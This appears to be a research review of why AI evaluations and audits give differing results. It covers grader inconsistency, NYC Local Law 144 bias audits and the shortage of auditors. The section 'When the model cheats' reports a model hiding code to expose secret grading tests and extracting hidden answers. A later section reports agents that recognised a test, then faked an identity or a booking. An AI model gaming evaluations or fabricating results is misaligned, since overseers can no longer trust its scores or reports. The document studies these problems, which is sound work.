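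Faults in the test environment can also lower a score. In the joint exercise, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts at the Intercode puzzles and 13 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong file name, which alone caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A second team that corrected the name would probably have reported a higher score for the same model.

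Shared software can prevent some of these differences. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, handles the routine parts of running a test. When METR switched to Inspect from its own software, Vivaria, it ran five models in both on the same tasks from its old suite. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while o3's was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. On the new suite, three models had nearly the same time horizons in Vivaria and Inspect. Changing the software affected METR's results much less than changing the tasks.

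### The grader

Different graders can disagree, as Larsen's did, and a single grader can give the same work different marks. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test for agents that work with images and tools, separates this second effect from variation in the agents. When the same grader marked the same recorded runs three times, the standard deviation was 0.95 points for one model and 0.79 for another. Rerunning the whole test gave 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Three repeats give only rough estimates, but the grader seems to have caused much of the variation. Testers can avoid most of a grader's inconsistency by making it always choose its most likely answer, as the developers of Jais 3 did, but a different grader could still reach a different verdict.

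The wording of the criteria also matters. In the joint exercise, AI graders judged whether an agent's whole run was safe. They disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. For example, if an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it but some AI graders passed it.

Singapore and Korea later broke each verdict into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained a password-like key. Human reviewers then agreed with the AI grader on 99.3 per cent of the questions in Singapore's sample and 95.6 per cent in Korea's. Agreement on whole runs, which is a fairer comparison with the earlier exercise, was 91.7 per cent in Singapore's sample. That is still clearly better than in the earlier exercise, though the tasks and graders had changed too. Many of the remaining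 disagreements were about interpretation, where two humans might also have differed.

Even the same grades can produce different pass rates. In the report on the joint exercise, Canada's appendix gives one model's pass rate in English as 57.1 per cent, and France's gives it as 60 per cent. The report does not explain the difference, but excluding about eight of the 156 tasks as impossible to grade would be enough to cause it.

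### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different time horizons from the same runs. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in a trial submission that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

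METR normally runs each task six times. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR decides the score. It usually counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results under two other rules.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
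| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the first figure, while the last figure amounts to nearly seven working weeks. The top of the middle interval is more than five working years.

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for finding a loophole instead of doing the work. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

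METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based that conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, so a second team with only METR's test data could not have reproduced it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to their review.

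More runs would not have resolved the disagreement, because the three figures measure different things. Two honest teams could publish results that differ by a factor of more than 20 if they haven't agreed on a rule in advance. The amount of cheating may also vary between teams, since METR believes it depends partly on the prompts and the exact task wording.

A few cheating runs can distort a comparison even when they hardly change the average. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules about which data the agent could use, including the seven with the highest scores. A team that reported only its best result would therefore have reported a run that broke the rules. Excluding the 10 runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770.

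### Silent updates

A company can change a model without changing its name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of each agent and the name of each model, but the hosting services chose which build of the model to run and left no record of it. Any changes during the two days of their main experiment are part of the variation they measured, so the effect over that time was probably modest. It is still unclear how large the effect typically is over longer periods, such as when another team repeats a test three months later.

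Sometimes a company withdraws the model altogether. When METR changed its task suite, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. A team with its own copy of an open model avoids both problems.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so two teams may measure different behaviour if one team's environment looks more artificial.

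Testers have counted only a few clear cases of models recognizing a test. In the English part of the joint exercise, at least two of one model's 156 runs and five of the other's showed that the model knew it was in a simulation. Singapore and Korea found explicit awareness in only one of their 12 scenarios, a flight booking. These are minimum figures, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. METR reported substantial awareness in Sol but gave no rate.

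Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. One agent in the joint exercise created a false identity and submitted an official application with it, describing this as an exercise. In the flight-booking scenario, an agent could not open the booking site, decided it was in a demonstration, and made up a reservation. Both might have been more careful in real use. No study of these exercises has shown how much awareness of being tested changed the scores, so testers cannot simply correct for it.

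### What teams can reduce

| Source | What reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random output | Several runs of each task, with the spread reported | A little scatter, however many runs |
| Choice of tasks | More and more varied tasks; the same tasks for both teams | No agreed pool of real-world tasks to sample from |
| Elicitation and tools | Shared software, published settings, checks for broken tasks | Someone may still find a better harness |
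| Grader | Narrow questions, a fixed grader, human checks on a sample | Cases that depend on interpretation |
| Cheating | A rule set in advance; results under other rules; repaired loopholes | Cheating that reviewers miss |
| Silent updates | A saved version of the model, or open weights | Changes to hosted models that outsiders cannot see |
| Test recognition | Realistic tasks; reading the model's reasoning | Recognition that leaves no trace |

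Teams can remove much of the variance between their results by using the same software, tasks and grader. This makes their results easier to compare and is the better way to compare two models, but it can also hide a shared mistake, such as the wrong file name in the hacking puzzle. Separate pipelines are better for finding out whether a result depends on how someone built the test. Singapore and Korea kept theirs separate to see whether their findings held up under different conditions.

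Three sources of variation would remain even if teams agreed on every setting. First, nobody has defined the full range of tasks that a general-purpose model might face, so any selection is partly arbitrary. METR (2026) acknowledges that different reasonable choices could give quite different trends in time horizons. Second, a hosted model may change, and outsiders cannot check for themselves that it has stayed the same, though they can ask the developer to keep the tested version available. Third, a model may recognise the test, and outsiders have no comparable way to rule this out.

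## Why two auditors reach different conclusions

Two teams with the same test scores, logs and interview notes can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough.

### From evidence to verdict

Suppose a company claims that it adequately monitors its AI agents. Two auditors read the same logs and find that it monitored 97 per cent of last month's runs, but one passes the company and the other fails it.

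The two auditors may have read the requirement differently. "Adequately" could mean that the company monitors most runs, every run, or every run that could do serious harm. A written requirement to monitor at least 95 per cent of runs would have prevented this, but developers often leave out such numbers, as OpenAI did when it defined its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

The auditors may also have assumed different scopes. Perhaps the first considered only the agents that customers use, while the second noticed that all the unmonitored runs came from the company's own research.

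Two auditors using the same criteria and scope may still reach different conclusions because each has to decide how big a shortfall matters. Financial auditors call this materiality. An error in a company's accounts is material if it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who rely on them, and auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5 per cent of pre-tax profit. AI auditors have no agreed starting point. One would be hard to devise because faults in AI systems have no common unit, whereas accounting errors can be added up in pounds or dollars. An AI auditor might have to weigh a 3 per cent gap in monitoring against a single shared administrator password, and even a gap that small might include the one run that causes harm.

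If two auditors record only "pass" and "fail", a regulator cannot tell whether they disagreed about the meaning of the requirement, the scope of the audit or the threshold for passing. A few sentences of reasoning from each auditor would show which of these needs to be settled.

### How much agreement is a lot?

Larsen used Cohen's kappa to compare two AI graders, and it works for human auditors too:

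kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two auditors who each examine the same 50 controls, meaning safeguards and procedures such as access restrictions. Each passes 40 and fails 10.

| | Second auditor passes | Second auditor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor passes | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| First auditor fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

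The two auditors agree on 40 of the 50 controls, or 80 per cent, but auditors who pass most controls will often agree by chance. If each passed 80 per cent of controls at random, they would both pass a control 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail it 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 68 per cent, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. Kappa is this low because, as the table shows, at least one auditor failed 15 of the controls but both failed only five of them.

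Percentage agreement is even more misleading when failures are rare. If each auditor failed two controls, with no overlap, they would agree 92 per cent of the time, but kappa would be slightly below zero. A client would see nearly identical scores but completely different lists of problems.

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common failures are. If each auditor had passed 25 controls instead of 40, the same 80 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Another is that it counts a disagreement over a trivial control the same as one over a vital control. Anyone who publishes a kappa should therefore also publish the table it was calculated from.

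### One formula, eleven auditors

Written criteria should reduce such disagreements, and New York City has tested this on a large scale. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist employers with hiring or promotion. Every year, an employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias, and must publish a summary of the results.

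The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.80. For tools that give applicants a score, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. This should be impossible, because the formula divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group.

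DCI Consulting Group produced most of these audits. Because of how it combined data, it sometimes compared groups with a group other than the most selected one. Another audit seems to have chosen its comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2 per cent of applicants. The city lets auditors leave out the ratios of groups below 2 per cent.

The choice of comparison group can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 40 per cent of Black applicants, 50 per cent of white applicants and 60 per cent of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the pool. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.67 when they are compared with the smallest group and 0.80 when they are compared with white applicants. An auditor who always used the same comparison group would get repeatable results, but another firm might choose a different group and fail to reproduce them.

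The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. The table uses two invented employers to show how much this can matter.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Employer B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 (30%) | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 0.58 |

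The pooled ratio is worse than either employer's ratio because most of the women applied to Employer B, which selected few people of either sex. Pooling can also hide a disparity. If 300 women had applied to Employer A and 100 to Employer B, with the same selection rates, the pooled rate for women would have been 32.5 per cent, higher than the men's 30 per cent, and the report would not have shown Employer A's disparity.

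Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data, if any, was in the audit it had posted. They also found identical results in reports that different employers had posted, apparently because the auditor had reused the same analysis.

**Missing data.** In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and 20 more applicants did not give their sex. If those 20 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If it selected all 20, the ratio would be 1.00.

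Gerchick and colleagues worked out such limits for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. The figure fell to 28 per cent when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest.

If an employer has too little real data, the auditor can use test data instead, as auditors did in 16 per cent of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Another auditor could repeat that calculation but would learn nothing about the tool.

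Software can make the arithmetic uniform without settling these questions. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built a program to carry out the law's tests but still ran into problems with the data requirements, the impact ratios and data reliability (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025). The city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

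### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024, including auditors, lawyers and people who had worked for makers of hiring tools. They sent 42 invitations, and some firms that had published audits declined, so the interviews may not represent the whole market. Two researchers separately sorted the contents of each interview into 16 themes.

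The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for audits, some carried them out, some also advised on fixing problems, and some certified that an audit had been done properly. Many had worked with their clients before. Some thought an auditor should never give advice, while another wanted to work closely with clients because better record-keeping would improve the audit. The researchers also heard of employers that audited in-house and argued that another department counted as independent.

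One interviewee said the city gave almost no guidance on choosing data, so a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors said they would never do this. But honest auditors could also choose different rows, and a reader who saw only the final ratios could not tell that they had.

Other auditors described guesswork about applicants' race and sex. Some auditors inferred these from names, although the city forbids it. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women, because that is roughly true of the American population. A second auditor who refused to guess could not have calculated results by gender for that client.

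The interviewee who warned about choosing rows also objected to the formula itself. In older analyses of discrimination, the analyst chooses which groups to compare before seeing the data. Local Law 144 instead compares the other groups with whichever group has the highest selection rate, and that rate may be high only by chance. Suppose a fair tool gives every applicant a 50 per cent chance of selection, and there are ten groups of 20 applicants. The highest selection rate would typically be about 67 per cent and the lowest about 33 per cent, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.5. An auditor who applied the formula strictly would report a large disparity, but an auditor who first tested whether chance could explain the difference would not.

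### When no result counts as a failure

In American employment law, regulators generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. This is a rule of thumb rather than a legal limit. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, and an employer can keep using a tool whatever its ratios are. The auditor must publish the numbers but need not reach a verdict.

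Most of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed brought up the four-fifths rule, describing it as a flawed target that they had to address because clients still wanted a threshold. But even with a firm threshold of 0.8, auditors could apply it differently. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. When they treated each tool's results by sex and by race as separate sets, 23 per cent of the sets contained one. In an earlier, smaller collection, 4 per cent of individual ratios were below 0.8. An auditor who fails a tool for a single low ratio would therefore fail about half of the tools, while one who looks at the overall share of low ratios might fail hardly any.

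Some auditors and vendors gave their own verdicts. One auditor's dashboard rated results green, yellow or red, and every result for the tool was green even though the audit relied entirely on test data. Another auditor, BABL AI, said whether tools had "passed" various standards, including in audits where most applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool in any respect. That could mean the tools were good, the standards were easy to meet, or employers did not publish their failures.

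Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose an approach closer to financial auditing. They turned the law's requirements into written criteria so that an auditor can decide whether a company has met each one. They have carried out audits under the law, and argue that calculations alone do not capture the effects of bias. Written criteria would make it easier for two auditors to reach the same verdict, but readers still need to know what that verdict covers, because a company could meet every requirement for calculating and publishing its ratios even if the ratios were terrible.

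Many published audits also left out facts that a second auditor would need. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62 per cent of them. In 86 per cent, they could not identify the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. In some tables, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and people selected. Some employers or auditors put each new audit at the same web address as the last, so the old version disappeared.

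### Whether the law applies at all

An employer can avoid an audit by deciding that its tool is outside the law's scope. A tool falls within it only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could buy the same software, and only one might need an audit because their managers use the results differently.

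For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers for audit reports and for notices telling applicants about automated tools. The students found reports from 18 employers, about 5 per cent, and notices from 13, about 3 per cent.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, and some may have hidden the report on an obscure page of their websites. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. They also suggest that employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools may help explain why the published ratios looked so good. A company with bad results might rather risk a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day than give rejected applicants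 evidence for a lawsuit.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of potential non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

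The Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). According to a Comptroller newsletter reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

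A few borderline cases cannot explain a gap this large, but it does not show how much two equally careful teams would disagree, because the Comptroller's staff may have looked harder. They also called their findings "potential" non-compliance, so nobody had established that all 17 were real violations. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

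### A rubric for the whole system

Local Law 144 standardised a calculation but left most of the judgement to auditors and employers. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to standardise that judgement with a framework of four parts, which an outside assessor uses in turn.

The first is a responsibility matrix, which lists six groups of people, from the organisation's leaders to the communities that the AI system affects, against the stages of the system's life, from deciding whether to use AI at all to monitoring it in use. The assessor records how involved each group was at each stage, which shows whom to ask about each stage.

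For each stage, the assessor then follows an interview protocol, asking people what someone in their role should consider, what they were responsible for, and which tools or procedures they used. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

A maturity rubric then breaks each stage into topics and describes four levels of quality: Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. Each topic gets one rating for process and another for outcome, because a team might have consulted its users carefully and still built something that did not suit them.

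Finally, the assessor uses a report template to give the whole system one of four grades. The first means the assessor lacked the access needed to judge, so a reader will not mistake a lack of evidence for a bad result. The other three mean the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them without evidence of best practice, or meets best practice. Kim and colleagues also provide rules for turning the ratings into a grade.

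The rubric gives two assessors much more shared guidance than a word like "adequate" would, but they can still disagree. For example, one topic is whether a system fits into the way an organisation works. At both of the top two levels, the team has considered this and has approval for its plan, but the Intermediate level adds that there is "some room for improvement", for instance by asking more people. A team could nearly always have asked more people, so one assessor might choose Intermediate where another chose Industry-Leading. For outcomes, the Basic and Intermediate levels differ partly in whether the system follows "some" or "most" existing best practices.

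Kim and colleagues also give every topic equal weight. This removes one source of disagreement, but it means that a poor fit with office routines counts as much as poor monitoring.

Two members of the research team tried the framework on two real systems. The first was a tool for labelling business documents, which a large private company had built but abandoned before using it. They interviewed four employees and learned that the company had built the tool partly because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI. One employee described it as "building something that no one was asking for". The second was a tool to help allocate housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. The researchers interviewed seven people there, including a user who wanted to know how the tool affected people later but had no way to find out.

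The researchers then presented the framework to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. Most found it comprehensive and thought that professionals could learn to use it, although one considered it too high-level and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Two did not expect many errors in using it, but three thought that errors could come from differences in assessors' skills, inconsistent judgements or a failure to work out beforehand what information the assessor needed.

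The trials show that the framework can uncover real problems, but not whether its results are reproducible, because Kim and colleagues did not report having two teams grade the same system separately. They collected no data, performance records or documentation from the two organisations, so they could check outcomes only through what people told them. They also used what they learned from the first system to design the rubric, which makes that system a weak test of it.

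The researchers also met two familiar obstacles to repeating interviews. Some people without a technical background struggled with the questions, so the researchers concluded that assessors must be free to rephrase them. Both projects had lost or replaced staff, and one user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before.

### Audits with no auditor

Much of the published work on auditing AI systems is less structured than either the New York law or the Carnegie Mellon framework. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (August 2026), Davis, Martin and Moon reviewed research on what they call system integration audits, which examine how a model works with other software, its users and its surroundings. For example, a hospital might check how doctors use an AI system's advice when deciding which patients to treat first.

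The review covers 58 documents that met its criteria, out of 4,259 screened from six databases. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. The search ended in November 2024, so the review does not cover the embedded assessments of 2026.

Most of the audits lacked an independent outside auditor. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, and over half of the documents did not clearly identify the auditor. Several people, such as developers, doctors and users, often shared the work, with no one clearly responsible for the conclusion. Involving more people can uncover more problems, but if they disagree, a reader needs to know whose view prevailed.

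Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents described more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, with an average of seven qualities per document. Some qualities combined several others. For example, one audit catalogue used "trust" to cover fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security. Two auditors could therefore both report that a system was trustworthy after checking different qualities.

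The scope of an audit was not always clear. Davis and colleagues give the example of researchers who said they were auditing systems for classifying skin cancer but measured only how well the models performed. A model could do well on that measure and still harm patients if the clinic's software displayed its results wrongly.

Davis and colleagues also had to judge which documents to include. Their reviewers agreed on 82 per cent of the first 50, but the review does not report a kappa. If each reviewer had voted to keep half of the documents, 82 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.64. If each had voted to keep only one in ten, chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, and kappa would be zero. The reviewers discussed every mismatch, which should have caught many mistakes, but another team might still have chosen a somewhat different set of documents.

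## The shortage of qualified people

Good access and a written procedure are of little use to an assessor without qualified staff. Assessing a frontier model takes knowledge from several professions, and many of the people who know most about these models work for the developers or own shares in them.

### What a team has to know

| Field | What the team uses it for | A mistake it helps to prevent |
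|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Drawing out a model's full ability; examining its reasoning and internals | Mistaking a poor harness for a weak model |
| Test design and statistics | Choosing tasks; setting margins of error | Reporting chance variation as a real difference |
| Security | Attacking safeguards; checking how the company protects its weights | Passing a well-behaved model that is easy to steal |
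| Law and policy | Turning legal duties into things a tester can check | Testing against the wrong requirement |
| Audit practice | Sampling records, interviewing staff, handling conflicts of interest | Accepting a policy document as proof that staff follow it |
| Biology, chemistry and other specialisms | Judging whether an answer would really help someone cause harm | Counting a confident but useless answer as dangerous |

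Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who worked in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. (Groves had also led the interviews with New York's bias auditors.) The interviewees broadly agreed that the work needs technical knowledge, legal knowledge and risk management experience, and that hardly anyone has all three in depth. They preferred teams of specialists to teams of generalists, but specialists have to understand each other. A lawyer must explain a legal doctrine well enough for an engineer to design a test around it, and the engineer must then explain what the result means. A small firm may also be unable to afford so many specialists.

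People usually learn these subjects in separate careers. At a May 2025 panel held by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), the AI governance researcher Cari Miller said there was "no university course for this" (ICAEW, *Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, 2025). Gareth James, a partner at the accounting firm EY, thought that anyone who assures an AI system should have helped to build one. Few accountants have done that, so EY lets its staff experiment on the firm's own systems first.

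The title "AI auditor" also covers different jobs. The UK government, working with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, found that all AI auditors need to understand risks, regulation and the sector they work in. Those who audit governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge.

Technical knowledge can go out of date quickly. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues described the methods for evaluating AI agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. An evaluator trained on chatbots would therefore have to learn many new methods to evaluate agents.

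### How much of the shortage anyone has measured

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that 524 firms employed 12,572 people in AI assurance. This is the most widely quoted workforce figure, and it comes from a market study that DSIT commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. The firms were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialised assurance companies and 33 companies that DSIT calls "in-house adopters".

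Specialised companies and AI developers employ 96 per cent of these people, but DSIT does not say how many work for each. Specialised companies produce £0.36 billion of the market's £1.01 billion in gross value added. If they produce as much per worker as the rest of the market, they employ roughly 4,500 people, which leaves about 7,600 at AI developers. Not all of the 4,500 are auditors, since some sell software, training or advice. The study also leaves out nonprofits and research institutes, which do much of the outside work on frontier models. The study shows that Britain has a sizeable assurance industry, but not how many independent auditors the country has or needs.

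The evidence of a shortage comes from employers. While preparing its 2025 roadmap, the UK government held roundtables with industry and regulators, including one with assurance providers about auditors' skills. Providers reported that they struggled to find people with the full range of skills, and that smaller firms in particular had trouble attracting and keeping them. Employers should know whether they can fill their posts, but the roadmap does not state how many firms took part or how many had this problem, and it gives no figures for vacancies or pay, so the size of the shortage is unknown.

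In *Focus on the Future* (Chambers, 2026), a survey of 213 people in internal audit, 28 per cent were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. Optro, which sells software to auditors, commissioned the survey, and the respondents volunteered from its panel of customers. The result may be about right, but it covers only internal audit teams at ordinary companies and measures their confidence rather than their skill.

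Training providers have the clearest interest in a shortage. ISACA, an international association for IT auditors and related professions, polled 3,029 people and reported the results in a press release, *Digital trust pros say increased AI skills and knowledge needed* (2025). 84 per cent rated their own AI expertise as beginner or intermediate, and 89 per cent said they would need AI training within two years to advance or keep their jobs. The press release also advertises ISACA's new certificate in AI auditing. Most people in these professions will never have to audit a frontier model, so the poll shows a demand for training more than a lack of auditors.

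Employers may also be short of auditors because they do not fund the positions. In a survey of 373 heads of internal audit, mostly in the United States, 18 per cent said their staff had shrunk in 2025, up from 11 per cent the year before (Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*). The figure was 19 per cent in 2009, during the financial crisis. Training more people would not help a department that has lost the budget to employ them.

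### Expertise and independence

*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that many experts hold shares in frontier AI companies. Excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors, but letting them audit without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest.

An auditor who owns $1 million of shares in a developer would lose $20,000 by publishing an unfavourable finding that lowered the share price by 2 per cent. An auditor with $100,000 in an index fund that has 3 per cent of its money in that developer would lose $60 from the same finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore distinguishes direct from indirect holdings, recommending that the lead auditor own no direct shares in the company under audit and disclose any indirect conflicts. Other team members may own shares but must disclose them.

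This rule keeps more experts available than a complete ban would, but it lets someone with a large stake do important technical work. It can also be hard to comply with, because many frontier developers were still private companies in January 2026, when the proposal appeared, and former employees of a private company often cannot sell their shares at short notice.

Some experts have sold their shares in a developer but left it only recently. They may still have friends there, or be reluctant to criticise work they helped with. A cooling-off period makes them wait before auditing their old employer. These ties weaken during the wait, but their knowledge of the company's systems also goes out of date. If ten people a year left developers to become auditors, and each had to wait two years, 20 would be waiting at any one time. Most could presumably audit other developers meanwhile, but they would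 know less about those companies.

Waiting periods for auditors who want to join a developer make it harder for the developer to reward a lenient auditor with a job. But they could also discourage people from becoming auditors, since developers are among the most obvious employers for anyone with an auditor's skills.

Where a long wait would exclude too many people, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests hiring recent employees as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. For example, a former engineer could explain how the company's monitoring software works, while the lead auditor decides whether the monitoring is adequate. But the lead auditor might know too little to question the engineer's account, and in the worst case would lead in name only while a subcontractor did all the real work. The paper accepts this risk because it exists under any conflict-of-interest rules. It suggests making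 lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

Many university researchers also have the technical skills for audits, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving graduate students and academic staff extra training so that they can work on audits for additional income. They could still face a conflict of interest if they hoped to work for a developer later.

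All these rules make recruitment harder for assessors, who already compete with developers for staff. Developers can offer shares on top of a salary, but nonprofits have none to offer, and paying their staff in a developer's shares would destroy the staff's independence. Developers probably often outbid assessors, but the published evidence is indirect. The UK government heard that small assurance firms struggled to keep their staff, but not where those staff went. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that a body overseeing AI auditors would have to pay more than government salaries to compete for talent.

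### How many people would it take?

Suppose ten frontier developers each have two outside assessments a year, and each assessment takes six people three months. Those 20 assessments, at one and a half person-years each, would require 30 full-time staff. If auditors also checked a thousand deployed AI systems a year, at three person-months each, they would need another 250 staff.

The first figure depends heavily on the size of an assessment, and two of the engagements in 2026 offer a comparison.

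| Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Ten developers, two assessments a year, six people for three months | 30 |
| The same number of assessments, each the size of METR's at Anthropic (about 2.5 people for 11 weeks) | About 11 |
| The same number, each the size of Apollo Research's at OpenAI (six people for four months) | 40 |
| The original assumption, with staff spending 60 per cent of their time on assessments | 50 |
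| The original assumption, with a second team repeating every assessment | 60 |
| A thousand deployed systems, three person-months each | 250 |

None of these figures looks hard to reach. METR alone has about 35 employees, and even 280 people would be about 2 per cent of DSIT's estimate of Britain's assurance workforce. If a shortage of auditors is holding back frontier assessments, it is unlikely to be because too few people work in assurance overall.

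The sum treats everyone as interchangeable, though. If each team of six needs one specialist in biological weapons, the 20 assessments together need only five full-time specialists in that field. But each of the five has to understand both biology and AI models, have no disqualifying tie to the developer, and be free when the model is ready. If two of them took jobs at developers, the industry would lose 40 per cent of its capacity for this work.

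The 30 staff are enough only if the assessments are spread evenly over the year, with five under way at any time. If all ten developers wanted an assessment in the same quarter, the assessments would require 60 people, half of whom might have nothing to do in the next quarter.

Three months would not be enough for the higher assurance levels that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes. It may also be too short for software that helps doctors choose treatments, and far too long for a simple hiring tool. The thousand deployed systems is a round number, not an estimate of how many need checking. Most auditors of these systems would need to know about employment law or hospitals rather than biological weapons, so training them would do little to ease the shortage of frontier AI auditors.

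### Training and certifying people

In June 2026 the UK government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, chaired by BCS, the British professional body for computing. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that assurance providers need from their clients. The skills framework is meant to describe good work in each assurance role. It could later become the basis for certifying individuals, probably starting with AI auditors.

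The government's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common professional standard and defines separate specialisms. A similar arrangement in AI assurance could recognise someone as an expert in testing models without requiring them to be an expert in law. In September 2026, however, techUK reported that the sector had no agreed professional body or competency framework, though work on the framework was under way.

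Several organisations already certify individual AI auditors. BABL AI, one of the New York bias auditors, trains and certifies them, as does the nonprofit ForHumanity. According to ISACA (2025), the exam for its AI audit certificate has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. Governance and risk make up 33 per cent of the exam, AI operations 46 per cent, and auditing tools and techniques 21 per cent.

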